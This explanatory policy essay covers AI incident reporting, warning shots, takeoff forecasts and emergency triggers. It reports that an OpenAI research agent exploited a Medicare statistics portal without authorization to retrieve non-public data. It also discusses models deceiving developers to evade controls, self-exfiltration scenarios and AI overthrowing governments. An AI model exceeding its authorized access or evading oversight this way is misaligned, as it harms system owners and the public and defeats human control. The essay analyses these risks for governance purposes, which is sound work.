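
| Rule | Main requirements | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days | January 2026 |
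| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits of large developers | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Risk assessments, and incident reports within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | Duties under the AI Act since August 2025 |
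| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Internal safety teams and outside auditors; minimum standards for internal controls | Due by 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |

The deadlines for reporting matter less than which events must be reported. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require that harm has already occurred, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. Reports of these can help prevent later accidents but come too late to prevent the first. The fourth kind provides early warning. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California also requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

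None of the state laws sets a level of danger at which officials must act. California requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, but a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The penalties are also modest. The main duties in New York's law apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of that revenue threshold.

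Legislators and governors have loosened these duties too. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required incident reports within 72 hours and annual outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. New York's legislature passed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, then agreed with the governor to cut the maximum to $1 million. Illinois, by contrast, made its rules stricter on audits.

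The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission's main argument for delay was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Harm from these uses is likely to build up slowly, and the postponed duties could help monitor it.

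Law can also widen the range of risks a company monitors. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on how it meets California's law and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). It covers harmful manipulation, which is similar to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had dropped from its own framework a year earlier.

The White House Accord, signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards are due a month after that deadline, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard to audit against.

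### Cooperation when the threshold is uncertain

Anthropic justifies its new policy by arguing that developers can't hold back alone. Whether they could hold back together may depend on how well they know where the danger begins. In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg used games with real money to test how uncertainty about a tipping point affects cooperation.

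Players in groups of ten decided how many chips to put into a common pool. Each player could contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only that it would be drawn at random from a range, the narrowest being 145 to 155 and the widest 100 to 200. Players could make non-binding announcements of how much they intended to give.

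The cheap chips add up to only 100, so a group that wants to be safe needs the expensive ones. Within the range, one more chip is worth this much to the player who pays for it:

value of a chip = €15 / width of the range + €0.05

With a range of 145 to 155, which is 10 chips wide, contributing a chip is worth €1.55 to the player, more than the €1 it costs. With a range of 140 to 160, it is worth only €0.80, so a selfish player keeps the chip, although contributing it would be worth €8 to the group. Cooperation should therefore fail once the range is wider than about 16 chips (15 / 0.95).

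The players behaved much as this predicts. Groups that knew the threshold, or were only slightly uncertain about it, often avoided the loss. When uncertainty was greater, more players free rode and groups almost always fell short. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) applies this result to AI and adds that uncertainty about the consequences has the same effect. The added claim goes too far, since Barrett and Dannenberg found in an earlier experiment, published in 2012, that uncertainty about where the threshold lay harmed cooperation but uncertainty about the size of the loss did little damage.

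AI developers are in a worse position than these players, who at least knew the range. Developers also gain from getting ahead of each other, an incentive the game left out. But there are only a few leading developers, and governments can impose rules on them. The experiment involved small sums and a loss that fell equally on everyone, so it is more useful for understanding incentives than for predicting what will happen.

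The result bears on a recent proposal from OpenAI. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company wants developers to agree on successive capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. OpenAI argues that a shared rule would make it easier to hold back. But the proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold lies or how a developer would pass the check. Vagueness on these points makes it tempting for developers to leave restraint to others.

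### A registry of response plans

Even a precise threshold doesn't include instructions for what a power company or a hospital should do when a developer announces that a model has crossed it. Mengesha argues that company frameworks focus on prevention and that nobody has agreed on what to do when it fails. In a crisis, developers, cloud providers and governments would be discussing their plans for the first time, or acting without knowing what the others intended.

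The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write a set of scenarios, such as one in which a model copies itself out of its developer's computers but can't improve itself further. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file an "if-then" plan for every scenario relevant to them. Each plan would state what would make the organization act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and run drills.

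Suppose a cloud company plans to suspend suspicious accounts within an hour of a developer's alert, while the developer plans to spend six hours confirming the problem before alerting anyone. Each plan looks reasonable alone, but together they leave the model running for up to seven hours. A registry could reveal this delay before an emergency, just as a drill might have revealed that Kiribati's warning office would spend hours on forms in 2025.

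Good plans could earn lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Participants could also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. Players in the experiments could announce their intentions and still gave too little, which suggests that openness alone would not improve coordination as substantially as Mengesha thinks it might. The bond looks more important. In the version of the game with a range of 140 to 160, a selfish player gains €0.20 by keeping an expensive chip, so a penalty slightly above that would make contributing worthwhile.

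However, somebody has to rule on whether a bond's trigger was met. Malawi and its drought insurer spent months arguing over a similar question about maize, which is probably easier to assess than AI capabilities. A company might also write a trigger so narrow that nothing would ever meet it, to avoid losing its bond.

Mengesha names other weaknesses. The scenarios could be too narrow to cover dangers that spread from one field to another, or too broad to prepare for. Companies might file impressive plans that they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out. Participants might mistake a filed plan for readiness, and industry or officials might influence the choice of scenarios to suit their own interests. Rival companies and states also have reasons to hide what they can do, so a worldwide registry is unlikely soon. Mengesha suggests starting within one country or industry, with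 a few scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises. That would be cheap enough to try without waiting for agreement on thresholds, and the exercises would quickly show which plans participants were not ready to carry out.

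## AI warnings in 2026 and what followed

Governments received two notable AI warnings in the second half of 2026, both from the companies that built the AI. In September, OpenAI told Australia that an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, had broken into a government website in June. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The first warning came after the break-in was over, but the second came before anyone had reported an attack that used the weaknesses.

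### The Medicare breach

In November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the break-in, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) builds a timeline from them. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was working on a request to research medical spending. It was an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It got the server to carry out instructions without an account or password, and retrieved public and non-public data.

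OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching through billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the email the next afternoon during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 23 September.

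| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 |
| Internal record to email | At least 29 |
| Email to prime minister's office | 9 |
| Prime minister's office to public | 4 |

A legal reporting deadline would have shortened only the second stage. California's 15-day deadline would have saved about two of the fourteen weeks, and a breach this small might not have counted as a critical incident there. The longest delay came because nobody at OpenAI noticed the break-in when it happened, so closer monitoring of agents would have saved more time than a stricter deadline.

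The delay mattered even though the agent had finished by about five in the morning, because the flaw in the portal stayed open until September and anyone else who found it could have used it. OpenAI's email was a useful warning to Services Australia about the agency's own website, but it came twelve weeks late.

The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or passwords. Albanese called the direct implications "minor" and the incident "completely unacceptable".

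The political response was quick. On 24 September the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published the *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review of reporting duties, how agencies pass warnings upwards, and whether the law deters such incidents. Four days later OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The government also told departments to check their outdated computer systems urgently, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. The chief executive, Sam Altman, did not attend, as Pearlman (2026) notes in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

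On 10 November, the government announced it would set up an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could penalise companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. The government also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm.

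Australia's plan for a regulator came seven weeks after the public disclosure, far faster than governments usually move. Australia already had an AI Safety Institute and was drafting national AI standards, which helped because ministers could add powers to an existing plan. But most of the response has not yet been implemented. The recommendations call for officials to consider time limits for reporting but set no rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government has not specified the penalties and expects to legislate in 2027. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) adds that it isn't clear whether the break-in violated any Australian law. If another company's agent did the same thing this month, that company would probably have no new legal duty to report it.

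### The weaknesses in cryptography

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers usually agree on a secret key using calculations that are easy to perform but very hard to reverse. Older methods include RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring huge numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography. Cryptographers have known since the 1990s that a large quantum computer could break both. The US standards institute, NIST, therefore published replacements in 2024, called post-quantum standards, that use different mathematics.

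AI has now made the change more urgent. In the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI say their researchers separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and do not affect NIST's new standards. The companies say they promptly told the US government and worked out with it what to disclose and when. In Canberra, by contrast, government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before they were ready.

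On 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the agencies as saying that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day one of the three, the National Security Agency (NSA), urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to the new standards. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies also called for a faster switch.

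People disagreed about how alarmed to be. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects some of the reactions. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. British officials confirmed the discovery but saw no immediate threat. According to Bloomingbit (2026), the Financial Times reported that the research had not broken RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets, after which the government and the companies coordinated their statements.

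"No immediate threat" and "switch at once" can both be right. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they can. Suppose someone sends a message in year *t*, it has to stay secret for *s* years, and an attack becomes practical in year *a*. The old cryptography fails to protect the message if:

*t* + *s* > *a*

Suppose messages must stay secret for five years and an attack becomes practical in year eight. Messages sent under the old system after year three are then exposed. An organisation that switches in year five exposes two years of messages, while one that switches within six months exposes none. If messages must stay secret for ten years, those sent today under the old system can no longer be protected from anyone who has recorded them.

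Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own switch to quantum-resistant encryption several years from now, but they now aim for the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. They could move this fast because the replacement was ready. The NSA's advice also came shortly before an existing 1 January deadline under its own standards (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Quantum computers would have forced organisations to change their cryptography anyway, so switching early comes close to a no-regret measure. Organisations could act on the first message without knowing any details, which is what Japan wanted from its tsunami warnings after 2011.

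Most organisations, however, can't switch by themselves. A hospital has to wait for the manufacturers of its scanners and software to supply an update. The NSA's guidance is aimed mainly at sensitive government systems and their contractors, and for everyone else the statements are only advice.

Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods, the dates of discovery and the names of the affected algorithms. This makes an attack harder, but it also leaves defenders unsure what to replace first and prevents outsiders from checking how promptly the companies reported. Documents released to parliament made that check possible for the Medicare breach. The secrecy may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so a third group could too, and the companies point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

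The new standards could also turn out to have weaknesses. Otto reports that researchers expect attacks to improve, and that the best measure of readiness is how quickly an organisation can replace one algorithm with another. An organisation that spends 2027 installing the new standards in a way that makes them hard to replace will be unprepared for a later warning.

### What makes a warning shot effective

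A warning shot is an AI event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger credible. Such an event might not happen. Researchers who want to halt the development of more powerful AI have set out criteria that a warning shot would have to meet to change policy. The grades below apply those criteria to the two warnings of 2026 and are open to dispute.

| Criterion | Medicare breach | Weak cryptography |
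|---|---|---|
| Timely: early enough to prevent the larger danger | Probably | Probably |
| Visceral: people feel it | Weak; no patient was hurt | Weak; the problem is abstract, though markets fell |
| Sudden: there is one clear moment | Yes, when it became public | Yes |
| Unexpected: it changes people's beliefs | Yes, as Australia's first case | Partly; experts expected quantum computers to do this |
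| Attribution: people see AI as the cause | Yes | Yes |
| Backlash: people turn against further AI development | Partly; new rules but no limit on AI research | Very little |
| Response available: a workable policy is ready | Partly; standards were in draft | Yes for cryptography |

The high marks for attribution depend on the companies' honesty, since nobody outside OpenAI had noticed the Medicare breach. A worse event could be much harder to trace. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and a virus designed with AI's help might look natural. If AI then helped develop a vaccine, people might conclude that the world needed more AI.

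Both events of 2026 had a mild version of this effect. Australia's cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, said the government should use AI to find flaws before others do. Anthropic and OpenAI justified testing their models on cryptography as a way to give defenders time. These are reasonable responses to insecure computers, but they do nothing to slow AI. People who want secure networks can therefore count the cryptography disclosure as a success, even though it achieved almost nothing for those who want a halt.

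The severity of an event is a poor guide to how strongly the public reacts. A cyberattack in 2015 cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours and made little lasting impression outside the security profession. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, but never reached the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became involved. People may also get used to repeated attacks before any one of them shocks the public.

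Like the links of a warning chain, the criteria must all hold at once. If an event had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the seven criteria in the table, it would meet them all about 21% of the time (0.8⁷). The 80% is invented, and the criteria are clearly related, since sudden events also tend to be visceral. There may also be more than one such event. Three would give about a 51% chance that at least one meets all the criteria, if the first two did not make people indifferent to the third.

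### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the ozone hole

Past warning shots have only sometimes led to international agreements. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released very little radiation and killed nobody at the time, but around 140,000 people left the area. The United States overhauled its nuclear regulation, and within nine months the industry had set up an institute to inspect its own plants. Other countries sent observers and reviewed their emergency plans. No treaty followed, because the harm stayed in one country and American regulators could fix the failures.

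The Chernobyl reactor in the Soviet Union exploded on 26 April 1986. Soviet officials kept quiet until workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden measured abnormal radiation two days later, and Sweden demanded an explanation. Fallout spread across much of Europe. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted two binding conventions, one on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents and one on providing help after them.

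They could work so fast largely because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already existed. It employed nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was already a member, so nobody had to decide in the middle of the Cold War who should host the talks. The nuclear industry also copied the American inspection institute worldwide, so Three Mile Island did eventually contribute to international cooperation.

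The response to ozone depletion took longer. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, and for about a decade industry lobbied against regulation. In March 1985 governments signed a framework convention that required no cuts. Two months later, British scientists published their discovery of the hole over Antarctica. By September 1987 governments had agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which set limits that they could tighten later and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. By then the chemical company DuPont could profit from substitutes and had stopped opposing regulation. The world has since phased out about 98% of the chemicals, compared with 1990 levels.

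Five conditions seem to have helped in the successful cases:

- an institution that could bring countries together
- a clear cause
- harm that crossed borders
- governments with compatible interests
- a solution that was ready to use

The list is plausible, but it comes from a few famous cases chosen in hindsight, so it can't establish which conditions are necessary. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. This may be because the harm was mostly within Japan, but governments also had less left to agree on because they already had the 1986 conventions.

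AI currently meets two of the conditions fairly well. Harm crosses borders easily, since a model running for an American company can break into an Australian website, and the cause has been clear so far. AI meets the other three less well. The leading AI powers are rivals, safeguards are incomplete, and no international body has the IAEA's mix of technical staff, treaty lawyers and trusted membership. AI also has no equivalent of Forsmark. Radiation sets off a neighbour's instruments even if the responsible government admits nothing, but Australia's systems gave no alarm in twelve weeks. A duty to notify, like the one in the 1986 convention, works much better if others can detect what a company or country fails to report.

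### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed an agreement without waiting for a disaster. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, sets out Andy Burnham's call for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

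The closest precedent is the ozone convention of March 1985. It required little, but it gave governments a forum and a legal text to build on when the evidence arrived. A weak agreement could do the same for AI, particularly if it created a shared channel for incident reports. Such a channel would have been a better place for OpenAI to send its warning than a public inbox.

The G20 includes both the United States and China, which any serious agreement on AI would need. But it has no permanent inspectors and normally works by consensus, so the compact may end up as a list of principles. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September. If the talks stall, Britain could have neither a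 compact nor a law, whereas Australia is preparing its own rules while it works on common standards with other countries.

### Whether to wait for a crisis

Chatham House, which published Bailey's famine studies, argued in March 2026 that rapid global progress on AI may have to wait for a crisis, and that the tools should be ready before one comes. The nuclear and ozone cases support both claims. Governments moved quickly only after Chernobyl and the ozone hole, and they succeeded because much of the preparation was already done. The argument also fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, which close quickly.

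People who want to halt the development of more powerful AI think it is reckless to wait for a crisis to prompt action. A suitable crisis may never come, or may come too late. It may also lead governments to invest more in AI, as a successful AI weapon probably would. COVID-19 caused at least 15 million excess deaths and fit most people's idea of a wake-up call, yet governments have spent surprisingly little on cheap protection against the next pandemic.

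The two sides agree that preparation should begin now. They disagree about whether developers should keep building more capable systems in the meantime. The answer depends on how much time there will be between a convincing warning and the danger itself. Governments took five months to agree on the Chernobyl conventions and more than two years after the discovery of the ozone hole to agree on the Montreal Protocol, both fast by the standards of diplomacy. The delay after Chernobyl did little harm because the next accident of the same severity came 25 years later. If AI went from a minor break-in to an uncontrollable system within a year, governments would have little time to put even a treaty as quick as those of 1986 into practice.

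Chatham House is probably right about how governments behave, but it still isn't safe to rely on a crisis. Governments can take some steps without a treaty, as the Australian case shows. A staffed email address and a rule on whom to call next could have saved most of the nine days Canberra lost.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi raises a different objection to creating urgency before any crisis. He argues that repeated urgent declarations about AI dull attention. If so, the public may have stopped listening by the time there is something specific to do. Aid workers saw something similar in Somalia, where the warning map was red every year.

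Research on storm warnings found that false alarms usually reduce people's response only slightly, but this is limited evidence against Floridi's objection. People who receive a storm warning learn what to do and by when, and within days they know whether the storm came. Readers of a declaration that AI threatens humanity often get neither clear instructions nor a quick outcome, so they can't tell whether it was a false alarm, correct or early. Floridi's objection is therefore stronger against general declarations than against a message like the NSA's, which named a specific change and the systems that needed it. Burnham's speech falls in between, since he warned of a tipping point without giving a date but included a proposal that other governments can accept or reject in 2027.

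## Preparing for a fast AI takeoff

Some forecasters put a date on the tipping point Burnham warned of. The most alarmed expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, while others think full automation is more than a decade away. Emergency planners can't settle that dispute, but it affects how early they need a warning and how much disruption is worth accepting in response.

### The forecasts of November 2026

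The AI Futures Project is a small group of forecasters best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved the group's forecasts sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Before this update, Daniel Kokotajlo had expected the superhuman researcher soonest, and he gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

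The group used several methods, most of which extend a recent trend.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each gain in capability | July or December 2027 |
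| Tom Davidson's simple model of a feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them depend on data from one company, Anthropic, or on METR's study of it. That study influenced the forecasters more than any other evidence. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's performance data, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the study as finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. If the causes multiply, AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues use.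 Three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

The true figure could be much lower. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. The same calculation starting from 1.4 gives a speed-up from AI of only about 1.3. Outsiders can't easily judge which estimate is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic did so on the grounds that the information could help other developers move faster.

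AI progress has also accelerated before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The change came in April 2024, around when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step. Acceleration from a new training method may fade as the easy gains run out, whereas a feedback loop would get stronger. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain Anthropic's acceleration, but thinks AI assistance probably mattered less than other causes in late 2025.

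The forecasters' own record gives some reason for caution. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised that estimate to 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. By November they thought the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Forecasts that change this much in a quarter are a good reason to make plans that don't depend on a timetable.

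### Patel, Erdil and the feedback loop

Three days after the group's update, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a similar change of mind in his essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

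Part of his evidence comes from AI companies. The heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 a day over the summer. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI's figures measure spending, which may have grown faster than results, and Anthropic's depend on what it counts as leading.

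AI's progress in mathematics influenced Patel more. In 2024, AI could barely solve problems from a high-school competition, and by autumn 2026 it had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful new questions. Patel answers that AI research depends on this less than mathematics does, because a company mainly wants training recipes that work, even if no one knows why they do. That is a fair reply, but it overlooks how much more computing AI research needs. A computer can check a proof with little computing power, while testing a new recipe on a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. If chips are the bottleneck, having many more good ideas will speed up AI research much less.

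The disagreement between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is largely about this bottleneck. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, asked both about a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself by finding ever more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of chips. This might fit ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. He also sees about a 20% chance that some intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance of an explosion by then above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

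The difference between these two forecasts matters less for emergency planning than it seems. A town with a 20% chance of a tsunami in the next three years would build a warning siren. Both men agree that the world needs a plan and lacks one, though Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development. Paul Christiano, who proposed the economic test for slow takeoff, is closer to Kokotajlo. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano sees a one-in-three chance, on the current path, of superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year.

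### Google's two accounts

Within seven weeks, Google DeepMind gave two different impressions of how much AI was contributing to its progress. Google's October *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI had begun to automate parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. On 29 November, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

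Both accounts can be true. Kavukcuoglu was describing AI that helps people design, train and debug its successors, and Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that he did not claim the process runs on its own. AI can help with every step of a project without making the whole project faster if the staff are mostly waiting for chips. The laboratory also released three more Gemini 4 models after the one in the October report, so the facts may have changed between the two accounts.

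An official who had to decide whether Google had crossed a threshold could do little with either statement. Regular figures of the kind that *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes would be more useful. One proposed measure is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, instead of to people. Others would track whether AI speeds up capabilities work more than safety work, and whether human oversight keeps up. A sudden jump in monthly figures like these could act as a trigger, as a sharp rise in child malnutrition could have done in Somalia.

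### How much lead time a trigger gives

How much warning a trigger gives depends on how fast AI is improving when it goes off. Let *D* be the level of ability at which a system becomes dangerous, *T* the level that sets off the trigger, *d* the time in which ability doubles, and *r* the time needed to report the result, decide and act. Then:

time to spare = *d* × log₂(*D*/*T*) − *r*

A trigger set at one-eighth of the dangerous level of ability leaves three doublings before that level is reached. These take 18 months if ability doubles every six months, but only three months if it doubles every month. If testing and reporting take a month, the decision takes six weeks, and carrying it out takes two weeks, the whole response takes three months. That leaves 15 months to spare in the slow case and none in the fast one.

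To keep three months to spare, officials have to set the trigger lower as progress speeds up. A lower trigger causes more false alarms, because progress has more chances to stall, or safeguards to catch up, before the danger arrives. The last column below assumes a 10% chance of one or the other at each doubling.

| Ability doubles every | Time from one-eighth to danger | To spare after a three-month response | Trigger needed for three months to spare | False alarms at that trigger |
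|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 18 months | 15 months | 1/2 of the dangerous level | 10% |
| 3 months | 9 months | 6 months | 1/4 | 19% |
| 2 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1/8 | 27% |
| 1 month | 3 months | None | 1/64 | 47% |

The 10% figure is invented, but any chance of stalling gives the same pattern. With monthly doubling, nearly half of all alarms would be false even if every test were perfectly accurate.

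The table also assumes a steady pace. If AI is speeding up its own development, successive doublings might take six months, three months and six weeks. All three would then take ten and a half months, so a planner who had counted on 18 would be seven and a half months late.

The doubling time for the length of coding tasks AI can complete is already shortening. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lowered its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5, depending on the forecaster. At four months, three doublings take 12 months instead of 16.5. However, a model that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous, and nobody knows the value of *D*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurements of the abilities that matter most for automating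 AI research are becoming less dependable.

Reporting can take months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. If ability doubles every six months, that delay covers about three-fifths of one doubling, but if it doubles monthly, the delay is longer than all three doublings between the trigger and the danger.

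Setting the trigger too close to full automation is a mistake for the same reason. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

Responding faster also leaves more time, without adding false alarms. With monthly doubling and a trigger at one-eighth, a one-week response leaves about twelve weeks to spare. Few organisations could decide on something this expensive in a week unless they had already agreed who decides and what that person may do.

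### Authority and means to halt

In Japan and Bangladesh, tsunami and cyclone warnings go out without a minister's approval. An equivalent rule for AI would let a named duty officer stop a training run as soon as a trigger is met, and give a wider group a few days to decide whether to restart it. The officer would need protection from dismissal for a false alarm. Otherwise, they would have the same incentive to wait as the aid officials did in 2011.

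Existing law only partly prepares governments for a fast takeoff. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but this power applies to models on the market. A fast takeoff would probably begin with unreleased models that a company uses for its own research. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to have a way to shut a model down completely before they started training it.

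Stopping a training run is technically simple. Developers save copies of a model at intervals, so an operator can end the job and resume later from the last copy. The main drawbacks are idle chips and delay. Switching off a released model disrupts other people more, because hospitals and banks may depend on it. This suggests halting training and internal research first and leaving older, better-understood models running.

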